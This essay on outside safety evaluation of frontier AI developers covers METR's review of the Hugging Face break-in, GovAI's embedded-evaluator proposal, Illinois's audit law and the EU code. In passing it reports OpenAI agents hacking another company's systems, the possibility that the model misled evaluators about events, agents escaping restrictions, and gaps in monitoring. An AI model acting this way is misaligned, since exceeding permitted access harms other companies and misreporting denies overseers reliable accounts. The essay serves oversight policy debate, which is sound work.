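There was so much material that the evaluators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. Copies of the same model had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model gave a misleading account of some events.

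The scope was narrow too. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the evaluators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were all out of scope. METR's 91-page report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it hardly shows whether OpenAI's new controls work. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its contents, so OpenAI's own word is still the only support for its claims about its new monitoring.

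OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. For commercial reasons, OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report had more than 100. METR stands by its conclusions, but discloses that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by its need for good working relationships with companies and its wish not to discourage others from inviting investigators in. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but any invited evaluator will feel the same pressure.

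In separate work, METR reported in October 2026 that it had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

### What GovAI proposes

Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at GovAI, want evaluators to examine at least the monitoring of a developer's internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of its models (whether they pursue the aims the developer intended). Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do comparable work. The developer would grant further requests unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with the evaluators.

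They recommend continuous assessment, with a targeted investigation after any serious incident or major change. A company that chooses when to invite evaluators may pick times when it expects a good result, and a fixed timetable gives it time to prepare. Other industries have had resident inspectors for years. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each plant, and the main federal bank regulator keeps a permanent presence at the largest banks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed to giving an outside team ongoing access, with desks and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised evaluators employee-like access. These promises are welcome, but the access would depend on each company's continued goodwill, unlike a nuclear inspector's.

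The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, with their methods, evidence and any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted, when it would carry them out and why it rejected the others. Critics of Microsoft's law enforcement assessment did not get this follow-up.

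Findings would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Serious or unresolved concerns would then go to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government body for cases where the company's governance fails, though they think this may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

At Anthropic, evaluators who thought a release unsafe would first report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This is a weakness, because the officer is one of the two people who approve releases and would already have approved this one. Sending serious findings to the board at the same time would be safer.

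### Secrets, lawsuits and staff time

An evaluator who works in a company's office may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project or see training methods that would be valuable to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed computers, supervision, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they may join a competitor. US law already makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With such restrictions, evaluators might be less of a risk than employees, who may be free to move directly to a competitor. On-site work can also be more secure than giving evaluators access to sensitive systems over the internet. The need for secrecy therefore justifies careful arrangements but not refusing all access.

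Legal exposure is harder to deal with. An evaluator's records can end up in court. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One, for example, to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. The evaluator could agree to warn the company of any demand for the records, where the law allows, and to seek confidential treatment for sensitive material. The company could promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies will still have to bear much of the risk, because an assessment that can't uncover embarrassing facts gives no assurance. They also point out that a voluntary system exposes only the companies that agree to be examined.

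Hosting evaluators takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff. Standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce the burden, and much of the preparation is similar to preparing for a new employee. Charnock and colleagues argue that preventing incidents could save developers money, and cite OpenAI's statement that the break-in caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is plausible, but neither of the first two assessments can be shown to have prevented an incident.

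The shortage of qualified evaluators may be a bigger obstacle than the cost to developers. Few organisations can do this work, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which Charnock and colleagues cite. Even a team of four at each of five developers would require 20 full-time specialists, many of whom would have to give up other research or testing.

### Who pays and who chooses

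METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free access to its models, which METR valued at about $400,000. METR needed the models to review the transcripts, and OpenAI raised the usage limits when asked. The free access is less troubling than a fee because METR could use it only for the investigation. But OpenAI still decided whether to invite METR, how long the evaluators could stay and which data they received.

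Under GovAI's proposed terms, evaluators would disclose conflicts of interest and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payment that depends on the findings. Evaluation organisations have an interest in the proposal because it would give them more work and influence. Rein, who carried out the assessment at Anthropic, is among the people thanked in the proposal for comments.

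Even with these terms, an evaluator who wants the company's next contract faces some pressure to please it. A regulator could instead assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all large developers. But the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well.

### Human rights are mostly missing

GovAI's list of further uses for embedded assessments includes the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training practices, internal governance and legal compliance, but not human rights. METR's two assessments covered agents that might act against their developer or attack other companies' systems. They did not examine whether anyone had suffered discrimination or lost a job opportunity. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess effects on individuals and groups, but of these checks, it provides the least access to information about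 what happens to them.

Part of the reason is that evaluators work at the model developer, where they can't see the employer's records of applicants the hiring agent rejected. An examination that covered human rights would have to include deployers. It would need lawful access to personal data, people who understand discrimination as well as software, and a way to reach applicants without going through the company. Even under EU law, the deployer carries out the fundamental rights impact assessment itself.

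For the hiring agent, evaluators could take 1,000 rejected applications from people with foreign qualifications and 1,000 from other people, and ask independent recruiters to judge them without seeing the agent's decision. They could then interview some of the applicants the agent had wrongly rejected. The published report could give the error rate for each group, but would have to leave out anything that could identify an applicant.

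Evaluators at a developer could start with less work by checking whether its monitoring covers harm to people outside the company. An evaluator who checked only whether agents could escape their restrictions might have missed the false murder tip in Anthropic's logs.

### What Illinois will require

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits only of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first meets the criteria, whichever is later.

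The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer must also describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can.

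*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first-violation maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold. Developers may worry more about a bad report that customers and investors can read than about the fine.

The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from companies reporting on themselves to outsiders verifying those reports, as in the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. But auditors will check a company largely against the company's own safety framework, so a company with weak thresholds can still pass. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

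The Act also covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The hiring agent could wrongly reject applicants for years and still fall outside the scope of an audit.

### What the EU code asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary tool for complying with duties in the AI Act, according to a statement by the chairs who led its drafting, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Developers that sign the code agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most advanced models for systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale.

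According to a summary in Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer is exempt from using outside evaluators if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could matter a great deal. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the pool of qualified evaluators as very small and the EU's own supervisory unit as short of resources.

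The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to providers of the most advanced models, not to AI systems built on them, such as the hiring agent. Evaluators under the code may get to see some of a model's internal workings and test a version with few safeguards. This goes deeper than ordinary testing through an API, but it still examines only the model.

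ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four risks that every signatory to the code must give particular attention: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code mentions fundamental rights only in a wider list of possible risks.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models, which are the legal duties behind the code. It reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the code. A signatory can still argue about how much access is "appropriate", which the code does not define.

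### Voluntary or mandatory

The strongest arguments for voluntary checks are speed and depth. METR examined working systems inside Anthropic 21 months before Illinois's audit duty begins, and an auditor who mostly reads records might never open such systems. Invited evaluators can also try out methods before lawmakers require them. OpenAI extended METR's stay and supplied more data than it had first planned, whereas a company facing a penalty might have supplied only what the law required.

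Industry groups argue that compulsory audits are premature. Chamber of Progress, a trade group, called the Illinois requirements "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that CCIA, a technology association, doubts that a credible body of independent auditors exists yet. Auditors are in short supply, but few people have a reason to train as auditors if companies don't have to hire them, and Illinois has allowed about 18 months to prepare.

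The main argument for mandatory audits is that the companies most in need of one can decline a voluntary audit. Anthropic's and Google's frameworks provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible", which leaves the decision to the companies. A mandate would also stop openness from being a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*), perhaps partly for this reason. Large developers can also afford an audit more easily than newcomers can, although the revenue threshold exempts small companies.

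OpenAI has since gone further, arguing in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules and accountability mechanisms. Its proposal would write state laws such as Illinois's into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A federal law could spare developers a different audit in each state. The Illinois Act already lets developers comply through a federal regime, including its audits, that the state designates as at least substantially equivalent.

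Others want the government to judge safety directly. Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026) calls for mandatory vetting to determine whether a frontier model is safe to release. After the Hugging Face incident, 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing and for government-led incident investigations with public findings (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026). Such an investigation would not have needed OpenAI's permission to examine the company's safeguards or planned repairs.

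The two approaches work best together. A law can require an examination and specify what it must cover and who sees the unredacted report, while evaluators and companies keep improving the methods. Illinois allows for this, since an auditor who has a right to all necessary materials and works on the developer's premises could do much of what METR did. Vetting models before release would also assess whether a company's safeguards are adequate, which a compliance audit doesn't do, but the government would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. It would still miss a model that the developer uses only internally, like the main one in the Hugging Face break-in, unless the vetting began before internal use.
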